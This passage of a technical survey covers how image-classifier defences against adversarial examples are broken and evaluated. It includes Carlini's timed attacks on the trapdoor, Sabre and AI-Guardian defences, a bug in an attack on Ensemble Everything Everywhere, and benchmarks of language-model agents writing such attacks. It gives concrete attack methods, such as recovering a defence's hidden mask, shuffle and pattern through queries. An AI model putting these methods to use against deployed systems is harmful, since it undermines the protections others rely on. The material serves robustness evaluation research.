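For example, suppose a detector gives higher scores to more suspicious images. It scores three clean images 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two adversarial examples 0.3 and 0.5. The adversarial image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If a better attack lowers the two adversarial scores to 0.05 and 0.15, the adversarial image scores higher in only one pair, and the AUC falls to about 0.17.

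Shan and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks at a bound of 8/255. They claimed an AUC of 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks, even when those attacks could make changes 6.3 times as large. Carlini tested this and timestamped his steps in minutes and seconds.

| Time | Step | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Sets up the code | |
| 26:28 | Starts writing a baseline attack, PGD on cross-entropy | |
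| 43:38 | Confirms that the baseline matches the paper's result | |
| 59:02 | Starts on a stronger attack | |
| 72:17 | Confirms the first break | 0.40 |
| 73:40 | Starts redesigning the attack | |
| 116:15 | Gets the redesigned attack to work | 0.25 |
| 124:54 | Starts adjusting settings | |
| 141:55 | Finishes the final attack | 0.017 |

Carlini spent the first 44 minutes, almost a third of the time, preparing and reproducing the paper's result. He explains that he couldn't trust his own attack results without this step. The first break took another 29 minutes, and he counted it only after testing his adversarial examples on a clean copy of the defence's code. This break already showed that the paper's claim was false. He spent the remaining 70 minutes improving the attack from moderate to complete success.

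### How the loss changed

The first successful attack was a conventional one. As Carlini (2020) explains in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, he maximised the classifier's loss minus a penalty for looking like the trapdoor:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}\big(h(x+\delta), \phi\big)$$

Carlini found the weight $\lambda$ by trial and error. A value of 5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked. Shan and colleagues had used the same formula in their own adaptive attack without success, and Carlini could not explain why his version worked. The short paper gives an AUC of 0.46 for this attack and the recording shows 0.40, both below 0.5.

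A fixed weight can waste part of the allowed change, so Carlini raised the classifier's loss while the network classified the image correctly, then lowered the similarity to the signature once it was wrong. He also adjusted the steps that raised the loss so that they would not make the image easier to detect. Bryniarski and colleagues later developed this method into orthogonal gradient descent.

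At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the final adversarial examples. Its AUC was 0.017. Rejecting the images with the lowest scores instead would raise the AUC to 0.983 on the same examples, but an attacker who knew about this change would aim for the scores of typical clean images.

Shan and colleagues had also claimed robustness against an attacker who does not know the signature. Carlini pointed out that such an attacker can estimate it. The defence works only if ordinary adversarial examples resemble the signature, so the attacker can generate such examples, average their hidden values, and use the average in place of $\phi$.

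Carlini called the break partial because Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and more layers to the defence, and he did not test the new version. The following year, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version with randomly chosen neurons. At an l-infinity bound of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 5%, their attack reached its target class undetected on every image, whereas the defence's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Once the attack was written, it ran in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

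### Sabre

Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. It appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Diallo and Patras claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% of the time against the strongest earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% by correcting one line of code.

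The published results contained several warning signs. Sabre appeared to keep about 93% accuracy at an l-infinity bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture grey. On a set of speech recordings, its accuracy was higher under 20 steps of PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). The comparison with earlier work was also wrong. Attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network normally succeed about 11% of the time at a bound of 0.3, but the paper reported over 70%, which made Sabre's advantage look much larger.

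The faulty line, in the test code, wrapped Diallo and Patras's filter in BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. They had described the filter as fully differentiable, and its true gradient was useful, but BPDA discarded it. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at a bound of 0.3, and to 0% when he raised the number of steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 0% at 8/255.

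Diallo and Patras accepted this result and changed the code. They did so three times in all, and Carlini broke each new version.

| Version of the code | Obstacle to the attack | Carlini's correction | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA | Remove it | 0% |
| Second | Rounding with a faulty gradient | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
| Third, May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels | Leave out the rounding during the attack | 0% |
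| Fourth, June 2024 | PGD steps that raise accuracy | Reverse the direction of the steps | 4% |

The second version shows how a gradient can exist and still be worse than useless. It rounded each pixel value to one decimal place, using a function that was supposed to be differentiable. If $u$ is the pixel value times ten, the function subtracts slightly more than the fractional part of $u$ and then adds 1 if it has to round up:

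$$r(u) = u - \big[(1+c)\,u - \lfloor u \rfloor\big] + (0 \text{ or } 1) = \lfloor u \rfloor - c\,u + (0 \text{ or } 1)$$

Here $c$ is a small positive constant. Proper rounding is flat between its jumps, but this function slopes slightly downwards there, with a derivative of $-c$. PGD under an l-infinity bound uses only the sign of the gradient, so even this small slope made every step move the pixel by the full step size in the wrong direction. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking he had seen.

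On MNIST, the second version of Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white, and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. This result doesn't show that the rest of Sabre helps, because other researchers had reported in 2017 that the same rounding alone limited attacks to a 13% success rate.

Carlini does not say how many hours the work took, and only the dates for the third version give an indication. He published his first results on 6 May 2024, using a CIFAR-10 model he had trained himself because the developers could not provide one. They released a trained model and new code on 24 and 27 May, and he broke the new version on 27 May. The attack therefore took less than a day, after a three-week wait for the model.

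The repeated changes also made it harder to say what Carlini was testing. Diallo and Patras first told him that the rounding was a necessary part of the defence and that they had left it out of the released code by mistake. In June they removed it and said that this version matched the original experiments. But it did not reproduce the published figures. Accuracy under their own PGD attack was 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. Before starting an attack, an evaluator should therefore record exactly which code and weights the developers claim to have used.

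Sabre's developers replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean running several known attacks and taking the best result for each image, and that they considered attacks designed for Sabre outside the scope of their paper. They also said that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. Carlini answered, convincingly, that an attacker who can calculate gradients can also use attacks that don't need them.

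### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, by Zhu, Zhang and Chen, appeared at the same conference a year earlier and relies on secrets. Its developers claimed 98% robust accuracy. Before classifying an image, the system covers part of it with a hidden pattern:

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M) \cdot Z$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the pixels the system keeps and 0 for those it replaces with the pattern $Z$. The network $f$ is trained to give the correct class for an ordinary image and a shuffled class for a covered one. The system classifies the covered image $t(x)$ and reverses the shuffle $P$, so its answer is $P^{-1}(f(t(x)))$.

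In this threat model, the attacker has the network $f$ but not the mask, the pattern or the shuffle. The attacker can send images to the defended system and see its scores. Carlini recovered the three secrets one at a time in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023).

1. **The mask.** He sent an all-black image, and then the same image with one pixel changed. If the scores stayed the same, the system was covering that pixel. Testing every pixel of a 28-by-28 MNIST image takes 785 queries.
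2. **The shuffle.** Training had taught the network that a partly covered image of class $y$ belongs to the shuffled class $P(y)$. A small change should therefore push images of class $y$ towards $P(y)$ more easily than towards any other class. Carlini tried each pair of classes for ten steps and kept the easiest target for each one. This used only the public network and no queries.
3. **The pattern.** With the mask and the shuffle known, he used gradient descent to find the pattern that made his copy of the system give the same scores as the real one. About 78 images were enough, and he could reuse those from the first stage.

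Carlini tested each stage of the attack on 100 newly trained models, and every stage succeeded on all of them. An attacker who has the secrets has a complete copy of the defence and can run an ordinary gradient attack on it. On the AI-Guardian developers' own MNIST model, at a bound of 0.25, the attack reached its target class on 92% of images. Carlini gives the remaining accuracy as 8% in one place and 0% in another. The 8% is probably the share of images that missed the target class, some of which the model could still have misclassified. The developers acknowledged that the attack works.

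Carlini does not give a total time for this break, but writes that breaking a published defence typically takes just a few hours. He began before he had the developers' code, so he first had to rebuild the defence from its description. He also records failed attempts, such as trying to recover the pattern before the shuffle, which could not work. His first successful method for finding the pattern needed hundreds of thousands of queries. GPT-4 wrote the attack code on his instructions, although he was sure he could have written it faster himself.

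### What the recorded times leave out

Carlini says that two and a half hours is not unusual for an attack, and that the attacks on the thirteen defences studied by Tramèr and colleagues each took about as long. At that rate, one person would have needed about 33 hours to break all thirteen, less than a working week. But he writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) that he and three colleagues spent two months breaking them.

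The two statements can both be true. Carlini does not say whether the four worked on the defences full time, and the two months probably included reading the papers, choosing the defences and corresponding with the developers. The recording starts when he opens the code and does not cover writing the paper. A few hours is therefore a fair estimate for attacking a weak defence, but publishing a check that the defence's developers can examine and answer takes longer.

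The recorded times also come from cases that favoured a quick attack. Carlini had been breaking defences for years. Shan and colleagues had given him working code and a trained model, and the trapdoor defence runs quickly. He chose AI-Guardian partly because he thought it was obviously insecure. Recordings of failed attacks are also rarely published. These times therefore do not show how long an expert needs for a typical defence, or how long a less experienced person needs for any defence.

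Getting the defence to run can take longer than attacking it. Bryniarski and colleagues had to convert the trapdoor models from one software library to another, and they rewrote a second defence because its developers' MATLAB code was difficult to use. They did not record how long this took. Older defences may depend on software that no longer installs, and some developers never release trained weights. An evaluator then has to rebuild or retrain the defence, and risks making the kind of mistake that weakened the first evidence against stochastic activation pruning.

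Carlini could stop after 142 minutes because he had adversarial examples that anybody could test. If he had found none, more hours or weeks of work might still have produced some, so these times don't measure how long it takes to confirm that a defence works.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Attackers can also make mistakes when they check a defence. This happened with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose loss surface and human-looking gradients came up earlier. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined two ideas.

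The first is to show the network several versions of the same image at once. For CIFAR-10, the defence makes copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network then classifies the whole stack.

The second idea is to combine predictions from the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when a picture of a dog is altered so that the last layer classifies it as a car, earlier layers may still classify it as a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the outputs with a rule they call CrossMax. An ordinary average is easy to manipulate because one predictor's extreme score can outweigh the rest. CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining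 score from all the scores for that class, and takes the median for each class.

Suppose three predictors score an image of a dog, and an attacker has fooled only the third.

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Predictor 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

Averaging gives "car", while CrossMax gives "dog". When the predictors are layers of one network, the defence uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

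Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their defence, without adversarial training, had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The best models in RobustBench at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the defence's reported figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have put it first on both datasets.

The CIFAR-10 claim was already weaker than it looked before anyone built a new attack. The 72% is for three complete copies of the defence combined, and a single copy scored 53%. Both figures come from only 128 images, so the standard error is about 4 points, about as large as the claimed lead with adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which they ran at the very end without adapting it to their defence.

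The paper's result for a smaller network trained from scratch also calls for caution. The main result is 64.06%, but the same row gives 44.53% after the second of AutoAttack's two stages. The higher figure is probably the accuracy when the finished images go through the network again with new random noise, which is a reasonable way to score a randomised defence. But the gap of about 20 points suggests that many of the images had fooled the network only by a narrow margin, and an attack that kept altering them to widen that margin might have done better.

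The check appeared in November 2024 as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. They attacked a demonstration version of the defence that Fort had made public, which had scored 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They had reason to distrust that figure because of the spiky loss surface and the 60% score on the planted-example test, so their attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. In the corrected version of the study, the final attack reduced accuracy to 10.9% on 100 images. The standard error at that sample size is between 3 and 5 points, so chance cannot explain a drop of 51 points.

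### The attackers' own bug

The first version of the study had reported an accuracy close to zero because the attack code contained an error, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round should have kept the image within 8/255 of the original. The code instead applied this limit relative to the previous round's result, so the changes could add up to more than 8/255.

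Fort measured the largest change to any pixel value after each of the first four rounds. The values were 8/255, 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255. In one finished example the largest change was 83/255, which is more than ten times the limit and easy to see. After 20 rounds the change could in theory reach 160/255.

The small linear classifier used earlier shows why such an error is serious. It decides by the margin $2a - b - 0.4$, which is 0.2 for the input (0.5, 0.4). At a bound of 0.05, the worst allowed change lowers the margin by 0.15, so the classifier is provably robust on that input. An attack with this bug reaches (0.45, 0.45) in the first round, where the margin is 0.05. The second round starts from there and reaches (0.4, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1. The attack would then report a break, although no change within the bound can break the classifier on this input.

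Fort found the error when he tried to reproduce the result with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes. His results did not match, so he examined the attackers' code. The lead author confirmed the problem on 10 December 2024, 18 days after the study first appeared, and Florian Tramèr, its senior author, apologised publicly two days later. Fort, who had the strongest reason to look for a mistake, could find the exact line because he had the attack code. Access to the attack code had also been decisive with stochastic activation pruning.

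The correction raised the measured robustness from almost none to a little, but did not restore the original claim. Fort argues that the defence is still meaningfully robust. He measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 using a properly limited attack on a stronger version. Zhang and colleagues had not tested that version, so their 10.9% doesn't apply to it. But unless the true figure is far above 20%, Fort's attack removed more than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan had claimed, and put the defence well below the top of the ranking.

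Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, he asked the audience to classify two altered images from a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the defence's wrong answers, seeing a road where the label was "house" and a mountain where it was "sea". If an attack changes what a picture shows, the classifier isn't wrong to change its answer. However, two images are very little evidence, and Fort does not report how the audience labelled the unaltered pictures. CIFAR-100 images are so small that people may be unsure about the originals too. A proper test would show both versions of many images to people who do not know which are which.

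### Scoring the finished images separately

After the error, Zhang and colleagues saved their adversarial images and scored them with a separate script. The attack program no longer decided whether it had succeeded. A scoring script of this kind can be short:

1. Load the original test images from the dataset, without using any copy that the attack has handled.
2. Load the saved adversarial images, check that every pixel value is valid, and measure the largest difference from the original.
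3. Count any image outside the bound as a failed attack.
4. Run the remaining images through a fresh copy of the complete defence, many times if it is random, and compare the answers with the correct classes.

The second step would have exposed the bug immediately. In the linear example, the attack's own code measures two changes of 0.05, each within the limit, but comparing the final input with the original shows a total change of 0.1.

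The script also protects against errors in the attacker's copy of the defence. Carlini left out Sabre's rounding during his attack on the third version, but put it back before measuring accuracy so that his result applied to the defence Diallo and Patras had proposed. Because their attack had run on converted models, Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial images to the trapdoor defence's developers, who confirmed that the images evaded the original detector.

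Two sides can settle a dispute without agreeing on how the attack works if both are willing to test saved adversarial images. Carlini offered Sabre's developers a set of images that fooled the fourth version of the defence, but they would not check the images despite several requests.

### Claims and checks since 2025

Some developers now check their own defences this way. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a test-time defence for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The defence corrects an image when the network's response to altered copies of it drifts in a consistent direction. The paper includes two attacks designed to break the defence. One triggers the correction while raising the whole system's loss, averaged over random draws.

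The paper compares this defence with an earlier one, TTC, on six datasets. On CIFAR-100, the defence that did better against ordinary PGD fell from 86.27% accuracy under PGD to 5.83% and 11.25% under two adaptive attacks. The attacks took less than a second per image. To its credit, the paper publishes the lower figures next to the PGD result, which alone would have made the defence look highly robust.

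Other recent claims still rest on the kind of test that gave misleading results for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The randomised classifier of Habibi and colleagues scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, both without adversarial training. These figures come from the same version of AutoAttack that was used to support the claims of 72% and 48% for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The new classifier works differently, so it may not fail in the same way. An evaluator could begin with the saved-image test and a plot of the loss surface, then look for an attack based on how the classifier uses its randomness.

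## Can the check be automated

AutoAttack runs without tuning, but building an attack for a particular defence has usually required an expert. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this part of the check cannot be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and they had to adjust each attack to its target. Since then, one group has written a program that searches through combinations of known attack techniques, and another has given language models the code of published defences and asked the models to break those defences.

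### Searching through known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts mostly recombine the same techniques. They built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that makes three kinds of choice:

- **The attack and its settings.** The tool has eight attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Square Attack. It also chooses settings such as the number of steps and whether to average over random draws.
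- **Changes to the network.** It can remove a layer or apply BPDA to it, using either the identity or a small network trained to imitate the layer as the stand-in.
- **The loss.** The options include cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and feature matching, using either raw scores or probabilities.

The tool can remove any layer whose output has the same size as its input, whatever the layer does. In the small linear classifier, for example, rounding turns two numbers into two numbers, so the tool can remove it, run PGD on what is left and find the input (0.4, 0.5). It then tries that input on the original classifier, which also misclassifies it. An input found on the altered network counts only if it also fools the original defence.

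There are far too many combinations to test them all on every image. The program first picks the changes to the network, using Auto-PGD as a trial attack. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tests those on 200 images and keeps four, then tests those on 400 and keeps one. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 25,600 if all 64 combinations ran on 400 images. The program repeats the search on the images that are still correctly classified, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

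Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended models for CIFAR-10. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for defences with non-differentiable parts. The tool found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples on ten models and did about as well as AutoAttack on the other 14. The table shows five of the results.

| Defence | Bound | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the search |
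|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Input transformations by Guo and colleagues | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Adversarial training by Carmon and colleagues | 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.51% |

The first two results needed more computing than the tool normally uses. The usual three attacks lowered the detector's accuracy to 39.54%, and a sequence of eight lowered it to 26.87%. Stutz and colleagues, who developed the detector, had lowered it only to 31.6% with attacks they designed themselves. On the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, the normal search lowered accuracy only to 63.56%. Yao and colleagues then allowed 30 seconds per image for each attack. The search took about 26 hours and the finished attack another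 38. Accuracy fell to 17.70%, so an evaluator who had stopped at the normal limit would have missed most of the adversarial examples.

On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the search changed the result by less than 0.1 points. Adversarial training leaves the network with ordinary gradients, so the program had little to repair. The finished attacks ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack on these models, but finding them took another 9 to 13 hours per model, so the total time was longer.

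The tool relies more on human experts than these results suggest. Yao and colleagues chose its components by studying published adaptive attacks, and some of the 24 models use defences those attacks had already broken. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, had broken the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All at 8/255 by estimating the slope from random samples, which left 0.16% accuracy. Yao and colleagues partly addressed the problem by removing this method from the tool, which then found another attack that left 2.31%. This was a fairly easy test, though, because AutoAttack alone left only 5.40%.

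Yao and colleagues say that such a program still can't invent a new type of attack, so their results contradict only part of the 2020 claim. A program can do much of the tuning if somebody has supplied the right components, but it can't add a missing one. Once an expert adds a new component, the program can try it on every later defence. When Yao and colleagues made the search space four times larger, their tool needed only 1.5 times as long to find equally strong attacks.

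More recent tools also automate the choice of attack. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) describes a framework with more than 50 attacks that checks for gradient masking before it runs the attacks that need the most compute. He reports that 92% of the cases it flagged involved masking. That figure doesn't show how many cases of masking the tool missed, which matters more to an evaluator deciding whether to trust a high robust accuracy.

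### A benchmark made from published defences

A language model can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of components. When Carlini broke AI-Guardian in 2023, GPT-4 wrote the code but he supplied the ideas. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do the whole job. It used agents, language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

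To collect defences, the researchers started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence. The researchers then checked these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They included only a few of the dozens of papers that propose variants of adversarial training, because those variants can all be attacked in the same way.

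Most of the 211 would not run, even after a few hours of work on each. Some needed software libraries that were years out of date, and others had no instructions for training the model. The 46 usable papers gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one version of the code. Earlier sections discussed several of these defences, including Sabre, the trapdoor defence, DiffPure and Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

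The other 24 defences in the benchmark come from an online course on evaluating robustness that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin released in 2020. These are also real defences from the literature, but rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare them to capture-the-flag exercises, the puzzles that computer security specialists use for training. By comparing results on the two sets, they could see how much of the difficulty came from the messy code of real research projects.

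### What the agent receives and how it is scored

For each defence, the agent can receive the source code, a working way to run the defence, the perturbation bound, 1,000 test images and the paper that proposed the defence. It has to return altered versions of the images, with no limit on computing time or failed attempts. The l-infinity bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. In early trials, giving the agent the paper didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, because the agent usually got stuck before the description of the defence became useful.

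Scoring needs no expert judgement, because a short script like the one described earlier can check the returned images. The score doesn't depend on how the agent found the images or whether its explanation of the defence is correct. Few research tasks are this easy to score. If an agent writes a proof or a scientific paper, somebody has to check its reasoning.

Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Under this rule, an agent can run an excellent attack and still fail. The adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 89.69%, so a successful attack would have to lower it below about 45%, but neither AutoAttack nor the search by Yao and colleagues got below 59%. On one of the similar networks in the benchmark, trained with TRADES, the best agent lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%,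 which counts as a failure even though it may be close to the best possible result. No agent should therefore be expected to score 100%, and Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy for every defence as well as the success rate.

A success on the benchmark is also weaker evidence than a published break. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings. One implementation classifies only 8.9% of clean images correctly, so it can't be working as the defence's developers intended.

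### Four steps and where the agents failed

Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 the paper and code for each defence and asked for an attack. None of the models broke any defence, even with eight attempts. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, each broke between one and three defences. The researchers therefore built an agent that works through four steps in order, as a human attacker would.

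1. Write a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns the defence's class probabilities (the forward pass).
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Run a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, to see whether the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model got through at each step.

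| Model | Forward pass | Differentiable version | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Sonnet 3.7 did best, and half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had calculated any gradient. Many defences alter the image in ordinary Python code, which is hard to rewrite as operations on arrays. With some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct function but rejected it because its output didn't exactly match the original's. A person who knew that the defence was random would have expected the outputs to differ.

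The agent failed on nine more defences at the second step, nearly always because some part of the defence had no obvious differentiable version. It failed on another nine at the third step because the gradient existed but was useless. In one case, the agent had wrapped the whole non-differentiable part of the defence in a function and set the gradient to the sum of the input pixels. The program then ran without an error, but unlike a proper BPDA stand-in, this gradient was unrelated to how the classifier would respond.

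The agent failed at the last step on only two defences. Both obfuscated their gradients, and the agent never found the right remedy. Many other defences that rely on obfuscated gradients had probably dropped out earlier, so the low number doesn't mean that the agent found them easy. Carlini and colleagues caution that success at the middle steps is partly a matter of judgement, because "usefully differentiable" has no exact definition.

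Old software caused many of the agents' failures. Sixteen of the 51 implementations use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them. The models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Without those 16, Sonnet 3.7's success rate would have been 31% instead of about 21%.

Models built to reason at length before answering mostly did worse. The model o1 got further than Sonnet 3.5 in each of the first three steps but finished half as many attacks. Asking o3-mini to advise Sonnet 3.5 after every five actions also lowered the success rate.

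The average cost per defence ranged from $0.51 with Sonnet 3.5 to $3.74 with o1, much less than paying an expert for an afternoon. A run through all 75 defences apparently took between 24 and 56 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defence. These figures leave out the hours people had already spent getting each defence to run.

### The results in 2025

The March 2025 preprint and the version published that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, report on different models. The ICML version is by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the same team listed in a different order.

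| Agent | Version | Teaching defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | March and July | 75% | 13% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | March | 54% | 21% |
| Opus 4 | July | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | July | 87% | 37% |

The preprint gives two different success rates for Sonnet 3.5 on real defences. The text gives 13%, based on 6 out of 51, which is closer to 12%. A graph caption gives 9 out of 51, or 17%. The count of finished attacks supports the lower figure, and the conference version keeps it.

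The teaching exercises were a poor guide to performance on real code. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Sonnet 3.7 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but better on real code. There are only 24 exercises, so each is worth about four percentage points and small differences in score mean little.

Part of the improvement between March and July may come from combining agents. In the preprint, at least one agent broke 20 of the 24 teaching defences (83%) and 14 of the 51 real ones (27%). If a defence also counts as broken in the July ensemble when any agent breaks it, these are the percentages to compare with July's 87% and 37%.

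### Published breaks in the training data

Published papers had already broken many of the defences in the benchmark, and the language models may have been trained on those papers or even on the attack code. An agent that repeats a known attack shows that it can program, but not that it can evaluate a new defence. At least seven of the 14 real implementations broken in the preprint belong to defences with published breaks: three versions of Mixup Inference, two of Sabre, one of k-Winners-Take-All and the purifier by Shi and colleagues.

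Carlini and colleagues did not think this had inflated the scores much. Success rates were low and did not rise significantly when the agent was given the paper that had broken the defence. The agents also failed on several defences with well-documented breaks, such as EMPIR and the trapdoor defence. On Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the best agent reduced accuracy from 85.2% on clean images to 83.7%. The published attack by Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 10.9% on their copy of the defence.

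These are good reasons to trust the early 2025 scores, but they may not apply to better models. An agent that can handle the programming could make much more use of an attack memorised in training. A fair test of a new model would need defences published after its training data was collected. Carlini and colleagues expect that they can update the benchmark this way, because developers keep proposing new defences.

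### Agents since 2025

The 2025 scores no longer reflect what agents can do, because difficulty with programming caused many of the failures and language models have since become much better at it. As of October 2026, no published score on this benchmark could be found for a model newer than Opus 4. The project's public collection of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still went no further than Sonnet 3.7 in March 2026. Talluri's 2026 paper also repeats the preprint's figures of 75% and 13%, although higher ones had been available since the previous July.

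The closest newer evidence is about language models rather than image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods developed stronger attacks on two defended models, and the paper argues that every defence should face at least this kind of automated search. Image defences may be easier for agents to attack because researchers have published far more techniques to build on. They may also be harder because much of the code is old and some defences take days to attack properly.

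An evaluator can already use an agent without knowing how good it is, if a separate script scores the images it returns. But even the best ensemble in 2025 failed to break 63% of the real defences, including some that people had already broken, so its failure on a new defence would have been weak evidence that the defence worked.

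## What a defence has shown when no attack breaks it

Most of the defences described so far lost much of their claimed robustness once someone attacked them properly. Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training the notable exception among defences that rely on testing instead of proof. Its record shows how much evidence years of failed attacks can provide and which questions they leave open.

### Adversarial training

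The developer looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that most raises the loss on one image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the developer attacks a batch of training images with PGD, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images, and repeats this with the next batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

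A low loss in adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, even on the training images, because PGD may miss the perturbations that maximise the loss. The network may also have learned to make the training attack fail without becoming robust, as in some TRADES runs, so it needs the same checks as any other defence.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced the standard model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47%, at a bound of 0.031. Two years later, AutoAttack reduced the published model's accuracy to 44.04%, about three points lower. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench still listed that figure as the model's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

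By contrast, the CIFAR-10 version of Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept losing accuracy as Zhang and colleagues made their attack stronger in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% |
| More draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

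If a model's measured robust accuracy stops falling while attacks improve, that is good evidence, though not proof, that better attacks would lower it only slightly. Researchers may also have lost interest in a 2017 model, and the ranking can only include attacks that somebody submits. The evidence shows that this model's robust accuracy is at most 44.04%, and the true value is probably not much lower.

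### The best scores in 2026

The table gives the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench's ranking page of 2 April 2026 (first row) and its software page of 22 May 2026 (other two rows). AutoAttack is the standard test for all three.

| Images | Bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
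| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

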